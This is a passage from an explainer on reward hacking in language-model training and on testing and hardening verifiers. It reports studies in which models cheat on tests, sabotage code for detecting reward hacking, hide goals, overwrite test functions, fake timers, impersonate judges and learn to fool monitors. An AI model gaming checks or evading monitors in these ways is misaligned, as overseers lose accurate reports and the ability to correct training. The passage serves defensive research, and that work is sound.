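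The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse on all six of the researchers' tests of misconduct. Its misconduct began to rise at about the point where it was cheating successfully in more than 2% of training episodes. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to hide bad ones. The control run had the same tasks, so the cheating is a more likely cause than reinforcement learning itself. But the model had learned from the documents which tricks to try, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided. Some changes to the training weakened the effect.

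Later work partly supports the finding. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a model's rate of cheating on tasks where cheating would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after it was trained on examples of cheating that did little harm. Both sets of tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for cheating to carry over. Faisal reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

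How far cheating spreads may depend on why the model cheats. A particular trick is no use elsewhere, but a model that has learned to do whatever it expects to be rewarded may cheat in ways it has never practised. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by giving models contrasting beliefs. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency during training.

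EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did this much more readily after fine-tuning on examples. If the researchers are right, the research on flawed rewards may understate the danger, because so much of it relies on Qwen models.

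Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments in which agents built on six frontier models could see a record of their teammates' work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A verifier that misses one exploit can therefore lead to cheating by agents that would rarely have cheated alone.

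## Testing and strengthening a verifier

Before using a verifier for selection or training, developers can search for wrong answers that it accepts. They need another source of truth, such as a known correct solution, because the verifier's verdicts do not reveal its mistakes.

### Auditing a test suite

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for wrong answers that pass the tests. In each task, unit tests decide whether a patch (a change to the code) fixes a reported issue. Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests and the start of the reference fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the issue. Rajan ran the tests on these patches and compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

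In 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch, for the web framework Django, worked only for the exact file names in the test. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 14 "hackable" tasks (28.6%), but in three of them the only exploit that passed the tests was the correct fix.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it averaged 57.8% over three runs, or 32.0% when the model could not see the reference fix. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be a valid alternative. The rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

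An attack measures what the tests allow rather than what models usually write, so Rajan also checked patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train a coding agent. Of the 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case described in the issue, and a language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. No person checked the model's judgments, and a second model's review would raise the 6.9% to as much as 10.5%.

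Repairing a test suite was harder than finding its gaps. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed it, so adding them would have made the suite reject correct code. Running every new test on the reference fix filters out such tests, but a test that passes may still not block the exploit. In one run, a language model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests on the exploits confirmed only one repair.

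These checks are cheap, with the model calls for the SWE-bench part of the audit costing $14.36. Manual repair costs far more and still leaves gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a related benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, given two attempts at each, one without seeing the tests and one with them.

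### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions. Ray generated wrong answers of known kinds, then added checks to each verifier one at a time.

| Task | Verifier after each added check | Wrong answers accepted |
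|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Reads the first number in the text | 100 of 120 |
| | Requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| | Rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | Allows almost no numerical error | 0 |
| Tool calls | Looks only for the required fields | 437 of 500 |
| | Checks the tool's name | 374 |
| | Checks the values of the arguments | 187 |
| | Rejects extra fields | 124 |
| | Rejects duplicate fields | 62 |
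| | Rejects any text around the JSON | 0 |
| Python | Accepts printed output as a pass | 55 of 100 |
| | Requires the function to return the value | 26 |
| | Adds hidden tests | 0 |

The order of the checks affects how useful each one looks. Rejecting contradictions removed nothing, possibly because the requirement for a marked answer had already removed those cases. The zeros are also unsurprising because Ray designed both the faults and the checks.

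In one test, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so these are errors only if the task requires the marking. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that this small set did not include.

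### How many wrong answers a test needs

Suppose a verifier accepts none of $n$ independent wrong answers. If its false positive rate is $f$, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$. A verifier that rejects all 100 wrong programs in a test could therefore still have a false positive rate of 3%, even if the programs are independent.

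How low $f$ must be depends on how the verifier is used. For filtering, the precision formula gives the limit. The table uses a true positive rate of 0.9 and the two generators from the earlier examples. It also includes a case where a system draws 100 answers to a task so hard that nearly all are wrong.

| Requirement | Highest acceptable $f$ | Wrong answers to test, none accepted |
|---|---|---|
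| 95% precision, generator right 20% of the time | 1.2% | about 250 |
| 95% precision, generator right 2% of the time | 0.10% | about 3,100 |
| Fewer than 0.05 accepted errors expected in 100 answers | 0.05% | about 6,000 |

If the verifier accepts a single wrong answer during the test, the last requirement rises to about 9,500.

Six thousand variations on twenty templates would not meet the requirement, because they are far from independent. The wrong answers should come from the generator that the verifier will judge, and someone has to confirm that they are wrong. For reranking, a low $f$ is not enough, and developers also need to measure selection error.

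The bound holds for filtering, which leaves the generator's answers unchanged, but not once training changes them. Suppose that one wrong answer in 100,000 has a form that the verifier always accepts, and that the verifier rejects all other wrong answers. A test on 6,000 wrong answers has a 94% chance of including none of that form, and its bound of 0.05% will then be correct. If training later makes half the policy's wrong answers take that form, $f$ rises to 50%. A new test on the policy's current outputs gives a valid bound, but only until further training changes them.

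### Rounds of attack and patching

Developers can automate the search for exploits and patch the verifier after each one. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three roles to language models:

1. A *hacker* tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
2. A *fixer* changes the verifier to block the exploit.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly, and the change takes effect only if the solver still passes.

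The loop repeats with the changed verifier until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a weak model find exploits that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. Fixers share patches between tasks that use the same testing software.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the results with stronger models. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, one known exploit replaces the clock function so that every program seems to take no time. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%.

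But the final verifier also rejected every honest solution, because the patches had broken the standard function for loading custom code. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference program as the solver, and it never called that function, so the fault went undetected. After a further repair relaxed two of the defences, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and the attacks still failed.

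On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which have less in common, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell less, from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, a new test compared the program's gradients with a reference, which blocked a faked result but also rejected solutions that added a standard regularisation term. Some gaps have no fix. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, and the verifier cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

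A later version of the method first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. It also replays known good solutions before accepting a patch. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 102 Terminal Bench tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, and the loss of honest solutions nearly disappeared. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

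| Verifier | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| In a sandbox and patched | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone eliminated more than half of the successful attacks by an agent that could not see the verifier, but very few of those by an agent that could. A policy in training normally cannot read the verifier, but it receives verdicts on thousands of attempts and may learn from them much of what the code would reveal. The 12.1% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for training.

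### Combining verifiers

If several judges make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them will usually not fool the rest. The benefit depends on how far their errors are correlated. For $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

This is the variance that $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. At that level, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result in practice, with almost no benefit from judges beyond the fifth. Mixing strong and weak models helps more. Adding five open-weight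 judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, although the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) showed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that when answers are reranked by the average score of several judges, the top-scoring answer among $K$ is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the average score. This holds if large errors are rare enough (roughly, no more common than in a normal distribution). With 64 answers and nine judges, this limit is about one standard deviation of a single judge's error if the judges' errors are independent, and about two if they have a correlation of 0.42.

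Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an argument like the one Moya and colleagues used for a single verifier. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were a point better. Taking the lowest score instead of the average, a cautious rule similar to pessimistic reranking, does not help when every judge overrates the same answer.

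Afrin and Shihab describe earlier experiments in which Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues also found that combining reward models often reduces overoptimisation, especially if the models already differ before they are fine-tuned on preferences. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that every member of an ensemble shared.

Shared errors can also make judges reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On held-out questions, Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still named 94% of them correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", so it had not forgotten them. A majority vote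 of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not show the problem.

### Debate training

Debate training adds a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a single model learned to act as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that stayed fixed, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If a share $r$ of the votes favoured the solution, the solver earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$. The correct answers were not used in this training, only to measure the results.

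Without the critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge, for example by inserting comments on its own solution. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and reward rose while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

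The steadier accuracy is probably worth more than the two extra points. Developers often use a language model as judge because they have no answer key, and without one they cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a round to reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Debate training was also slower, because only about half of each batch trained the solver and the learning rate was a quarter of the usual rate.

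The evidence so far comes from mathematics problems with definite answers, and not all of it is favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. One difference in set-up is that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems before training.

### Interventions during training

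Developers can leave a faulty verifier in place and add a monitor to check for cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The verifier calls a function named `run_tests`, which the model's program can replace with one that always passes. With no intervention, all ten training runs ended with the model cheating.

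Two interventions use the monitor's verdict: a *penalty* subtracts reward from a flagged answer, and *screening* removes the answer from the training step. In smaller experiments in the same environment, with a perfect monitor and three runs per setting, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%, compared with 79% for no intervention. A third method, *inoculation prompting*, needs no monitor. It adds an instruction to exploit loopholes during training and removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate cheating with the instruction. It gave only modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

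Real monitors did much worse than perfect ones. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in cheating, as the model learned to add explanations and printed test results that made its programs look legitimate. Artificial monitors with random errors did at least as well as real ones despite being no more accurate, because the model could not learn to exploit random errors. Four language models had similar accuracy as monitors before training, but the more capable ones generally held up better during it.

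Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, but when a strong penalty rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing answers that satisfied the monitor and were almost never correct. Screening put less pressure on the model to deceive the monitor, though some cheating still got through.

Easier problems also helped, since honest attempts then earned rewards more often. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hardest. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive and more capable monitors in two other tasks. In one, the flaw rewarded agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and the combination cut such agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without the flaw. In the other, the flaw rewarded made-up details in biographies, and the rate fell by 86 points when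 the monitor was a language model but by only 9 when it was a classifier that read the model's internal activations. They conclude that no intervention fully removed the cheating without some loss of performance, though the results on the medical task came close.

### Dividing the work between checks

Each of these methods leaves some errors, so developers should not use the same check to train a policy, choose a version of it and report how good it is. Training favours answers that exploit the check's errors, and choosing the highest-scoring version favours them again. The lookup table described earlier replaced a real compiler through selection by score.

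The training check has to be fast because it runs on every sampled answer. Developers can use a slower check, such as a larger set of hidden tests, to choose between versions of the policy. The final evaluation needs a third check, which developers run only after making all their choices, because any choice based on its result would also favour versions that benefit from its errors. Most of the work is writing the tasks and tests and keeping them out of training.

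Separate checks can make the same errors. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade one language model monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other monitors not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Checks that work in different ways, such as running the code and having a person read it, are less likely to fail together.

At regular intervals, developers have a person or an exact check label a fresh random sample of accepted answers, which gives them information that the training check lacks. Suppose that acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 42% to 38.5%. With 100 labels each time, the estimated change in this share has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, too large to reveal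 the 3.5-point fall. With 800 labels each time, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

Catching a modest decline can therefore take hundreds of labels each time, although far fewer would catch a collapse. Developers can also use the same labels for the audit correction described earlier, and those with an exact check can use it to give occasional oracle rewards. Labelling only accepted answers misses correct answers that the verifier rejects and answers that the policy has stopped giving, as with the former capitals. To find those, developers also need to label some rejected answers and refusals, and compare results by type of question. Labels do not help with mistakes that the labellers make consistently.

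Before training starts, developers can commit to a stopping rule based on the labels. If the estimated share of correct answers falls by more than sampling error would explain, they stop training and return to the best earlier version. A strict rule will sometimes end a run that was only delayed by random verifier errors, while a lenient one lets training reinforce an exploit for longer. Neither will detect a failure too rare to appear in the labelled sample.
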